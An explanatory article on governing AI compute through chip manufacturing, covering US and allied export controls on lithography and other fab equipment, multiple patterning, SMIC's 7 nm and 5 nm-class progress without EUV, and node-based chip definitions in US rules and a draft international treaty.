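# Governing AI compute by how chips are made: fabrication thresholds, their alternatives and the effect of new chip designs

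## How AI chips are made and where a rule can draw its line

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that supplies the computing power, or "compute", needed to train and run it. The United States does this through export controls on chips and the machines that make them, and several groups have drafted international agreements that would put AI chips under inspection. Every such rule must define its scope so that it covers chips for AI data centers without blocking those for phones, cars and washing machines.

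A fabrication threshold is based on how a chip is made. It covers factory equipment above a stated precision, or chips from a manufacturing process at least as fine as a stated one. A performance threshold is based on what the finished chip can do, and a quantity threshold on how many chips, or how much total computing power, one party holds or uses together. All of them use some feature of present-day hardware as a stand-in for usefulness in AI, and that feature may become a worse stand-in as hardware changes.

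### Why governments look to hardware

Anyone who has a copy of a dataset, algorithm or trained model can make another, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the case for governing hardware on four properties: hardware is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms make it. Large AI systems are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and draw industrial amounts of power; by the paper's figures, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips consume more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Hardware is excludable because whoever holds a chip decides who computes on it. Information is harder to restrict; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Hardware is quantifiable because an official can count chips and measure their speed, memory and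 connections, which nobody can do with researchers' talent.

These properties have limits. An operator could build underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centers do ordinary computing, so a satellite picture of a building doesn't show what its computers are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that an agreement between distrustful states should track chips from the factory onward, because inspectors who looked only for buildings would struggle with secret data centers and training spread over many sites. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants supply the chips. According to the notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), most AI chips as of late 2025 were made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC, using versions of a single process that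 probably only two or three plants could run. The notes allow for one exception, China's emerging domestic supply chain.

### From design to server

Engineers at a design firm first describe an AI chip's circuit in code, and electronic design automation programs turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing. Nvidia is the leading designer, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also names AMD and Broadcom. The main suppliers of the design programs are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and the British firm Arm licenses ready-made processor cores that designers can add to a layout. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its layouts to a foundry, a company that makes chips to others' designs. TSMC is the leading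 foundry for AI chips, with Samsung of South Korea a distant second.

The foundry builds the chip in layers on a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto the film through a mask, a step called lithography. Etching then removes material wherever the developed film leaves the surface bare, and deposition adds a thin layer of metal, insulator or semiconductor. The cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are the leading suppliers of etching and deposition equipment.

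Lithography largely determines how fine a chip's pattern can be, and the limit depends partly on the wavelength of the light. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print with light of 193 nanometers (nm), and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines with light of 13.5 nm. A foundry without an EUV machine can still print features finer than one DUV exposure allows by multiple patterning, which means printing a single layer in several passes. The extra passes take time and spoil more chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

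A single exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, which limits the size of a die, a single piece of patterned silicon. The H100's die is close to this limit at 814 square millimeters. A designer who wants a larger processor has to split it into chiplets, which are dies made to be joined with others in one package.

Packaging also adds the memory. AI calculations move large amounts of data in and out of memory, so most AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies connected by vertical wiring and placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips itself, but elsewhere in the industry separate firms package and test what the foundries produce. US rules call these firms OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. Server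 makers then mount the packages on boards, and data-center operators link thousands of servers together.

Some steps in the chain are much more concentrated than others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each step on the index that US antitrust agencies use, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging, where one firm has close to 90 percent of the market, scores 8,100, and HBM scores 4,174. Cloud computing, which draws far more public attention, scores only 1,410. Export controls work by threatening to cut off the concentrated inputs. Akimitsu notes that such an input makes up a small share of the final product's cost, so a higher price has little effect, but losing the input stops production.

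The concentration may not last. Chinese industry produced a 7 nm chip for Huawei phones in 2023, after the American controls began. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which a few manufacturers could build safeguards into most of the world's AI chips is shrinking, and that some of the safeguards need up to four years to develop and another four to spread.

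### Node names and transistor shapes

A label such as 7 nm names a process node, a generation of chip manufacturing. The number was once the size of the smallest features on the chip. Each generation shrank lengths to about 0.7 times the previous ones, which halved the area of a transistor, and the number fell to match. Later, the dimensions stopped shrinking in step, and manufacturers found other ways to pack transistors closer or make them switch faster. They still multiplied the number by about 0.7 each generation, giving 28, 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5 nm. On a 5 nm chip, the gates of neighboring transistors are roughly 50 nm apart. A smaller number still goes with more advanced manufacturing, as Sastry and colleagues note, but nobody can confirm the number by measuring the chip, and one company's 7 nm process may differ from another's.

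The shape of a chip's transistors is easier to verify than its node name, which makes it a firmer basis for a law. A transistor has a channel that carries current and a gate that switches the current on and off. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the silicon with the gate on top. This design works badly at nodes finer than about 20 nm because current leaks through the channel even when the transistor is off, so manufacturers raised the channel out of the surface. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In the newer gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Both designs are non-planar. A laboratory that cuts a chip open and examines it under an electron microscope can tell at once whether its transistors are planar.

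### How US export controls operate

Most of the binding rules so far are American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the Commerce Control List, whose numbered entries describe goods by their technical features. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Exporters need a license to supply listed goods to certain destinations, buyers or uses, and BIS announces in advance how it will judge applications. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced AI chips already needed a license for about 40 countries before November 2026. They also needed one anywhere in the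 world if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that require a license. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes two other instruments that extend the controls. The Entity List names particular firms and bodies, and the foreign direct product rule applies US licensing to certain goods that companies abroad make with American technology, software or equipment.

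A license binds the parties to a transaction, but much of what matters happens afterwards. Ansari points out that the chip controls depend on the ability to see where a chip ends up, notice when a restricted company rents equivalent computing power over a network, and stop a buyer from pooling many weaker chips. The controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities.

### Four places to draw the line

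A rule can apply to the chipmaking machine, the manufacturing process, the finished chip or the total quantity of chips. The choice determines what an inspector has to observe.

A rule can draw its line at the lithography machines used to make chips. The United States restricts sales to China of EUV machines and some DUV machines, and has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls with its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) is one of the US rules. To check compliance, an inspector has to establish which machine models are in which factories. This is very easy for EUV machines, which are the size of a bus and come from a single manufacturer that knows its customers. But finding an EUV machine doesn't tell the inspector which chips it makes, since the same plant can make phone processors one month and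 AI chips the next. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, recommend tighter limits on manufacturing equipment than on chips, because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built up a supply chain and then left the treaty could keep producing chips.

A rule can draw its line at the manufacturing process, classifying a chip by how it was made. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs under the AI-chip entry unless one of the stated exceptions applies. The rule identifies advanced logic chips by the 16/14 nm node or by non-planar transistors. The foundry's production records can show how a chip was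 made, and if they are unavailable, the chip can be sliced and examined under a microscope. Phone processors come from the same production lines, so a rule based only on process covers far more than AI hardware. According to If Anyone Builds It, separating out the AI chips would be simple, since current ones have large HBM capacity and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. It acknowledges that this describes only current chips, and designers could change both features.

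The main US measure of a finished chip is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the chip's operations per second with the bit length of the numbers it handles. Since October 2023, entry 3A090 has covered data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more; the H100 has about 15,824. An inspector can start with the manufacturer's data sheet and then run test calculations on a sample. But a manufacturer can sell the same silicon with part of it switched off, and the inspector then also has to judge whether the buyer could switch it back on.

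The rule of November 2026 is an example of a threshold based on total quantity. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the TPP of all the chips added up, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Separate sites are counted together if they work as one pool. The threshold is equal to about 760 H100s. On Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, those chips would draw roughly one megawatt, around one percent of the capacity of a large cloud data center, so neither a satellite nor a power meter at the gate would reveal them. An inspector needs the operator's records of what each customer rents and who owns that customer. The rule puts the burden of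 getting this information on suppliers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data center will not provide it, the supplier is presumed to have known of the prohibited use.

Nvidia has already responded to US chip controls by redesigning its chips. In October 2022 BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 under a definition based partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia cut that speed to 400 gigabytes per second, from 600 on the A100, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese firm DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS rewrote the definition around TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the die area that the rule counts. Nvidia then released the H20, which has fewer active cores but fast memory. The Congressional Research Service reports that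 this design suited running trained models.

Nvidia made those changes because of the rule, but changes made for ordinary engineering reasons can also move a chip across a line. The industry developed advanced packaging to get more performance out of a single product, but it may also let a firm combine several chips made with an older process into something that competes with newer ones. A redesign here therefore means any change in the architecture of a chip or system that alters how a rule applies to it, whatever the motive. Each kind of threshold should be judged by whether it still separates what it was meant to separate after such a change.

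## Limits on chipmaking equipment

The same lithography machine can print AI chips and phone processors, so an equipment rule has to sort machines by precision rather than purpose. The US rule of October 2023 sorts them by the wavelength of their light, the resolution of the image and how accurately they align one layer on another.

### How the US rule sorts lithography machines

Entry 3B001 of the Commerce Control List covers chipmaking equipment. It includes every machine that exposes wafers with light of a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, and therefore every EUV machine. It covers machines that use wavelengths of 193 nm or longer only if they meet two further criteria set by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

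One test concerns resolution, which the rule calls the minimum resolvable feature size:

resolution = (wavelength × K) ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and a wider cone gives a finer image. K stands for the rest of the printing process, including the light-sensitive film, the illumination angle and the mask design. The rule fixes K at 0.25 and covers machines for which the formula gives 45 nm or less.

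The most capable 193 nm machines, called immersion machines, keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The formula gives 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35, or 35.7 nm, for these machines, which is well below the limit. It gives 10.2 nm for a typical EUV machine, which has an aperture of 0.33, although the wavelength of an EUV machine is enough on its own to bring it under the controls.

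Whether the limit covers the immersion machine depends on K. The European Union's list of dual-use goods, as corrected in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), had the same limit of 45 nm but set K at 0.35. With that value, the formula gives 50.0 nm for the immersion machine, so the limit does not cover it.

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Resolution at K = 0.25 | Resolution at K = 0.35 |
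|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 51.9 nm | 72.6 nm |
| DUV, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 50.0 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 14.3 nm |

The immersion machine meets the 45 nm threshold only if K is about 0.315 or lower. With K at 0.35, as in the European test, a 193 nm machine would need an aperture of 1.50 to reach 45 nm. The aperture of a water-immersion lens cannot exceed the refractive index of water, about 1.44 at this wavelength, so the European test could not have covered any water-immersion machine. With K at 0.25, as in the American version, the required aperture falls to 1.07. The aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so the American version puts the boundary between dry and immersion machines.

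Both values can be justified on engineering grounds. The theoretical minimum for printing evenly spaced lines in one exposure is 0.25, while 0.35 is closer to what a factory can manage comfortably. ASML advertises a resolution of 38 nm for its immersion machines, which corresponds to a K of about 0.27. The US list seems to have once used the European value, since an undated copy from an equipment distributor, Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, sets K at 0.35 and has no other test for these machines. A government can therefore impose or lift controls on a whole class of machines by changing one number in a technical note.

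The other test is overlay, or how accurately a machine places a new pattern over an existing one. The rule uses dedicated chuck overlay, where the same machine prints both patterns. In October 2023 BIS set two bands, one for an overlay of 1.50 nm or better and another for an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. A machine with an overlay worse than 2.40 nm falls outside the entry even if it passes the resolution test.

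The looser band mattered because it includes ASML's NXT:1980Di, a widely used immersion machine with an advertised overlay of 1.6 nm. The machine is Dutch, and US export rules normally do not apply to a foreign product unless American parts exceed a minimum share of its value. BIS removed that minimum for machines in the looser band going to advanced chip production, unless the exporting country controlled them itself.

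Fourteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) moved the looser band into a new entry, 3B993, for equipment that helps make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses in making older ones. Exporting this equipment to China does not generally require a US license, but it does if the buyer is on a list of named companies or if the exporter knows that the factory makes processors at 16/14 nm or finer, or other advanced chips. The same model of machine can therefore need a license for one Chinese factory and not for another, so the exporter has to know what each factory makes.

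### Multiple patterning

A machine with a resolution of 38 nm can be used to make 7 nm chips. The closest wires on such a chip are typically about 40 nm apart, measured from the start of one wire to the start of the next, a distance called the pitch. Resolution refers to half the pitch, so the machine can print lines at a pitch of 76 nm in one exposure. The chip needs lines about twice as dense, which factories produce with multiple patterning.

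The simplest method splits the pattern between two masks. Suppose a designer wants lines at a pitch of 40 nm. The first mask carries every other line, at a pitch of 80 nm, which the machine can print. The factory exposes the wafer, develops the film and etches these lines into a hard layer underneath. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the second mask by 40 nm, and exposes and etches the lines in between. A final etch transfers the complete pattern from the hard layer to the chip.

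This method depends on overlay. If each line and gap is meant to be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 2 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 18 and 22 nm. Wires that are too close can leak or short-circuit. A third or fourth exposure adds its own error. The cut-offs of 1.50 and 2.40 nm are much smaller than the 38 nm resolution, but they equal 7.5% and 12% of a 20 nm gap.

A second method avoids much of this error by using the thickness of a film to set the spacing. The factory prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm and deposits a thin, even film over them. It etches the film away from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line, and then removes the temporary lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the pitch falls to 40 nm after a single exposure. Repeating the process on the walls reduces it to 20 nm. The method therefore demands less of the lithography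 machine and more of the deposition and etching tools. However, it produces long, regular lines, and a circuit needs breaks in them. The factory has to cut these breaks with further exposures, which must again be aligned correctly.

A machine that can expose 270 wafers an hour completes only 90 an hour on a layer that needs three exposures. Each pass also adds coating, etching, cleaning and measurement, and small losses at each step compound. In a hypothetical process with 30 extra steps that each ruined one percent of the remaining chips, about 74 percent would survive.

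Chipmakers knew before the controls that 7 nm chips could be made without EUV. TSMC began mass production of its first 7 nm process in 2018 without it, and introduced EUV in a later version. Intel also relied on multiple patterning for its 10 nm process, which shipped in volume years late. A ban on EUV machines could therefore make 7 nm chips harder and more expensive for a Chinese foundry to produce, but there was never a technical reason to think it would prevent production.

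### The tools around the lithography machine

A rule limited to lithography misses part of the process if the finest lines on a chip come from films and etching. The October 2023 rule therefore lists etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning tools, as well as EUV masks and the equipment for making and protecting them. Many items correspond to a particular feature of an advanced chip. To make a gate-all-around transistor, for example, a factory must remove silicon-germanium from between thin layers of silicon without damaging the silicon. The rule covers etching tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

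The December 2024 rule went further into multiple patterning, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as a way for older lithography machines to make advanced chips. The additions include:

- tools that deposit dense carbon layers, which hold a fine pattern in place during etching;
- instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm after a pattern has been developed or etched, if they also meet a condition on speed or integration;
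- instruments that map the shape of a wafer before exposure so that the lithography machine can correct for it;
- software that divides a design between several masks, or adjusts a mask to compensate for distortions in printing.

BIS notes that such corrective software can bring the smallest features from a DUV machine below 40 nm. The rule also covers anything designed to increase the number of wafers a listed lithography machine processes per hour by more than one percent. Such a low limit makes sense only if the aim is to limit production volume as well as precision. Other new items include tools that etch deep, narrow holes through silicon for the vertical wiring in high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

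These definitions are hard to make precise. The first American list, from October 2022, covered equipment "capable of" certain processes, and manufacturers pointed out that some of the wording also described tools used for 90 nm and 65 nm chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped one item and rewrote others to specify what a tool is designed to do. It also had to restore controls on dry etching tools that it had lifted in 2015, when manufacturers outside the main export-control group of countries were already selling comparable ones. The new text covers more exact equipment that the agency believes only member countries supply.

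Some definitions failed because they described an incidental feature, so a small redesign could have taken the equipment outside the rule. The 2023 entry for tools that deposit metal contacts in several chambers covered only tools that kept a high vacuum or an inert atmosphere between steps. A manufacturer might have achieved the same result at a different pressure, so BIS deleted the condition a year later and relied on how well the process performed. It made a similar correction for tools that grow silicon layers.

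The Netherlands and Japan, home to most of the leading suppliers outside the United States, have their own lists of controlled equipment. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, covering lithography, etching, deposition, heat treatment, cleaning and inspection. The Dutch rule followed that September and applied to immersion machines in the tighter overlay band and to some deposition tools. A year later the Dutch government took over licensing for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines, and in April 2025 it added more measuring and inspection equipment. An NXT:1980Di bound for China therefore needs a Dutch license even where it no longer needs an American one.

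Since December 2024, the American foreign direct product rule has also covered specified tools bound for China if the manufacturer used certain US technology, or if the tool contains a component from a factory that depends on such technology. Most modern tools contain at least one integrated circuit, and BIS treats this as a warning sign that the rule applies because it concluded that American equipment is common in chip factories everywhere. BIS exempts shipments from listed allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because it expects their governments to control the same goods.

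A separate provision restricts parts for Chinese toolmakers, to keep China from building the equipment it can't buy. This caused problems for American and allied firms that have components made in China, so BIS gave them a temporary license to keep using those suppliers. The December 2024 rule extended the license to December 31, 2026, for the least restricted goods.

### What SMIC has made without EUV

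The main test of these limits is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. It has ASML immersion machines but no EUV production machines, because the Dutch government has withheld EUV machines from China since 2019.

The best evidence comes from TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and examines them under a microscope. In July 2022, before the American equipment controls of that October, it reported that SMIC had made a bitcoin-mining chip with a 7 nm-class process. In September 2023 it found a more complete 7 nm process in the Kirin 9000S, the main processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. The bitcoin chip had a small, repetitive design that is comparatively easy to make, whereas the phone processor combined many kinds of circuit and went into a mass-market product.

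TechInsights found that the folding laptop Huawei released in 2025 used a processor of the same 7 nm generation as in 2023, although some press reports had expected 5 nm. That December, TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030 from Huawei's Mate 80 series and concluded that SMIC had made it on a finer process, called N+3, still without EUV. The company described N+3 as 5 nm-class but noted that it packs transistors less densely than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and expected the tight wiring to cause yield problems.

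Examining a chip under a microscope can show how a foundry made it, but not how many chips the foundry threw away. SMIC does not publish its yields by process, so estimates come from unnamed sources and officials. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm production and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's Ascend AI chips was close to 40 percent, up from about 20 percent. AI chips are much larger than phone processors, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so this figure is weak evidence of the yield for phone processors.

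Estimates of volume differ even more. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, though it may not meet that target. Sales of Huawei's AI chips are an unreliable measure of what SMIC can produce, because some of the chips contain dies that TSMC made before it discovered where they were going. TechInsights found such dies in samples of the 910C.

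### Did the controls work?

One reading of this record is that the controls failed. They aimed to keep China from producing advanced chips, but SMIC passed the 16/14 nm line, reached 7 nm and then moved on to something near 5 nm with machines it could buy legally at the time. Companies that commented on the October 2022 rule foresaw part of the problem. They told the Bureau of Industry and Security that controls by one country would encourage foreign customers to design American products out of their supply chains. That would cost US firms revenue and leave Washington with less to withhold. The Bureau later acknowledged that Chinese companies had kept buying foreign equipment made with American technology, and that China was funding its own toolmakers in response to the restrictions.

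The other interpretation is based on quantity and cost. TSMC had a 5 nm process in mass production in 2020, so SMIC's less dense version arrived about five years later. Prices are high and yields are low, so each usable chip takes up more of a limited stock of machines. On this view, the controls were never likely to stop a small number of 7 nm chips from appearing in phones. They were useful if they kept China from making millions of AI chips, and the limits on overlay instruments and wafers per hour fit that purpose better than a ban on a particular node would.

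The two readings partly concern different goals. If the goal was to stop China from reaching a node, the evidence from TechInsights shows decisively that the controls failed. The evidence that they restricted volume is much weaker, because it rests on yield estimates that no outsider can check. It is also hard to say how much of the shortfall came from the controls, because SMIC would have trailed TSMC anyway, given TSMC's decades of experience and many more engineers.

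Equipment limits can also become less effective at restricting volume even if chipmakers get no new machines. If the yield of an AI chip rises from 20 to 40 percent, the same factory produces twice as many working chips. If engineers cut a layer from three exposures to two, the lithography machine can process 50 percent more wafers for that layer. Equipment rules slow these improvements by blocking access to good measuring instruments, but they don't stop them. Chinese companies also bought large numbers of immersion lithography machines in 2023 and 2024, and a limit on new sales doesn't reduce that stock.

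Governments keep some control over installed lithography machines because the machines need spare parts, adjustment and software from their maker. One commenter on the 2022 rule worried that a Chinese factory could resell an entire production line to a military supplier, and BIS replied that exporters typically have staff on site to help run the equipment. Under the December 2024 rule, suppliers should investigate before they service a machine altered for more advanced work, or before they ship to a building physically connected to an advanced production line. How much control servicing gives depends on how well the factory could manage without it, and the factory's engineers gain practice with each year of operating the machines.

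### Other ways to print a pattern

Nanoimprint lithography uses no lens, so a definition based on wavelength and aperture cannot cover it. The machine presses a template into a soft film, and the detail of the template determines the detail of the pattern. The October 2023 rule has a separate provision for imprint tools that produce features of 45 nm or less. The following year's rule added limits on overlay. Tools with overlay better than 1.5 nm need a license for all of China, and those from 1.5 to 4.0 nm fall under the lighter entry. The Japanese company Canon has sold an imprint machine since October 2023 and claims it can print lines as narrow as 14 nm. The Chinese company Prinano announced in August 2025 that it had delivered an imprint machine to a domestic customer. Contact between template and wafer tends to cause defects, and by the end of 2025 no foundry was known to be using the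 method for leading-edge processors. Memory chips are a likelier first use because their regular patterns tolerate more faults.

Electron-beam machines draw the pattern directly with a focused beam and need no mask. Mask makers already use these machines, which can draw extremely fine lines. Zhejiang University presented one in August 2025 with a reported line width of 8 nm. The US list covers direct-writing machines with a beam of 15 nm or narrower, or with an overlay error below 27 nm. The practical limit is speed, because the beam draws billions of features one after another, while a lithography machine exposes a whole die at once. A laboratory could make a few prototypes this way, but not the hundreds of thousands of chips that large AI data centers need.

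The existing wavelength test covers X-ray lithography, because the entry expressly includes X-ray methods and their wavelengths are far shorter than 193 nm. Several companies abandoned the technique decades ago. An American start-up, Substrate, revived interest in October 2025 with printed samples and a plan for mass production in 2028, but it had not yet made working chips in volume. Directed self-assembly, in which a coating of specially designed polymers arranges itself into regular lines, is harder to classify. It adds detail to a coarser printed pattern, and the lithography section of the 2023 entry doesn't name it. A factory could in principle do this largely with ordinary coating, heating and etching tools, so a rule might have to control the chemicals.

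All these methods matter less at present than Chinese versions of the machines that ASML already makes. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from a Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. In December Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. According to Reuters, the government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML needed many years to get from its first prototype to reliable production, because a usable machine also requires very precise mirrors, a powerful light source and the ability to run almost without interruption.

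The technical definition would cover a Chinese-built EUV machine, because its 13.5 nm wavelength is below the 193 nm limit. But an export license applies only when goods or technology cross a border or change hands under US jurisdiction, and a sale to a Chinese foundry may involve neither. Exporting countries could then control only the machine's imported parts. An international agreement could cover the machine itself, but its inspectors could no longer rely on ASML's customer records to find every EUV machine.

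## Limits defined by process node

A rule that classifies chips by manufacturing process can cover a chip no matter which machine printed it, even if that machine was built in China. US export law sets the threshold at about 16/14 nm, and a draft international agreement from November 2025 sets it at 28 nm.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. It proposes halting progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and at first be the only members of its governing council. The coalition would ban training runs above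 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervise those above 10²². It would also restrict research on AI algorithms and use sanctions, visa bans and export controls to pressure countries that stayed out.

Limits on training are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Intelligence and police agencies would therefore use sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers to try to find existing AI chips, while officials tracked new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check how operators use the chips, at first through people on site and later perhaps through tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

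The text defines "advanced computer chips" as integrated circuits made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nm, and "AI chips" as a subset of them. The tracking and monitoring apply to AI chips, so a chip made at 28 nm or finer is not automatically covered. A processor from a 40 nm production line cannot be an AI chip under this definition, however well it runs AI models, and a factory that can make nothing finer than that has no AI chips to track.

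### The American definition

US regulation classes a logic chip, one that computes rather than stores data, as an "advanced-node integrated circuit" if it either has non-planar transistors or comes from a node of "16/14 nanometers or less". The regulation refers to a figure in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, for the meaning of 16/14 nm.

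Memory chips have criteria of their own. NAND flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, counts as advanced if it has 128 layers or more, because its makers add capacity mainly by stacking layers rather than shrinking them. DRAM, the working memory of a computer, counts if it meets any one of three conditions:

- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometers;
- a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter;
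- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, the vertical connections that HBM needs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes in its January 2025 rule how its DRAM limit changed. In October 2022 it defined the limit by a node name, "18 nm half-pitch". In December 2024 it replaced the name with the dimensions that the roadmap gives for that node, a cell area of about 0.0019 square micrometers and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. Six weeks later it changed these numbers because they left out factories it had meant to cover. The roadmap described a theoretical chip, and the 18 nm memory that factories actually produced had cells about a third larger.

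The memory criteria help determine which Chinese factories American suppliers need a license to equip. The foundry rule, which covers orders for processors, uses only the definition's logic criteria.

### What the transistor test adds

Logic nodes have the same problem with names, so the regulation adds a physical criterion, the use of non-planar transistors. Intel's 22 nm process, in production since 2012, used FinFETs from the start. Intel later developed a cheaper version called 22FFL, which it now offers to customers as Intel 16. A rule based only on the number would have excluded this version as 22FFL and covered it as Intel 16. The actual rule covers it under either name because FinFETs are non-planar.

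SMIC leaves the number out of the names of its finer processes, calling them N+1, N+2 and N+3. The US definition covers all of them because of their transistor shape. The parties to the draft agreement would have to agree that N+2 is at least as advanced as 28 nm. That would be easy, since TechInsights and others put it in the 7 nm class, but agreement could be hard to reach on a process close to 28 nm.

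| Process | Transistors | US definition | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm, any foundry | Planar | Outside | Outside |
| TSMC 28 nm and 22 nm | Planar | Outside | Covered |
| STMicroelectronics 28 nm FD-SOI | Planar | Outside | Covered |
| GlobalFoundries 22 nm FD-SOI | Planar | Outside | Covered |
| TSMC 20 nm | Planar | Outside | Covered |
| Intel 22 nm | FinFET | Covered by shape | Covered |
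| TSMC 16 nm | FinFET | Covered by shape and name | Covered |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm FD-SOI, announced in 2016 | Planar | Covered by name | Covered |

Fully depleted silicon on insulator (FD-SOI) is the main planar alternative to the FinFET. The manufacturer builds the transistor in a very thin film of silicon on top of an insulating layer, which reduces leakage without raising the channel out of the surface. European companies use it for car and radio chips. Because FD-SOI transistors are planar, they don't meet the shape test in the American definition, which would cover an FD-SOI process only if its node name were 14 nm or finer. The 12 nm process in the table would have been covered this way. The French laboratory CEA-Leti is working on FD-SOI at 10 nm, so the node-name test may still matter.

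Nearly all the chips that the two definitions treat differently are planar chips made at nodes between 28 and 20 nm. The 28 nm node is the finest widely used one that a factory can reach without multiple patterning, because TSMC's closest wires at that node are about 90 nm apart and an immersion machine can print lines 76 nm apart in one exposure. Many more factories, including several in China that equipment controls have not much affected, can therefore make "advanced computer chips" than can make chips that meet the American definition.

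### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when the United States cut off Huawei's access to foreign foundries. In October 2024 TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor at the time, and found a die made by TSMC. According to Reuters, the die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese design company with links to the bitcoin-mining firm Bitmain. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese authorities. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

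Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's later 910C uses two dies, so even the lower figure is enough for a million processors. The head of BIS estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and at that rate a million would take five years.

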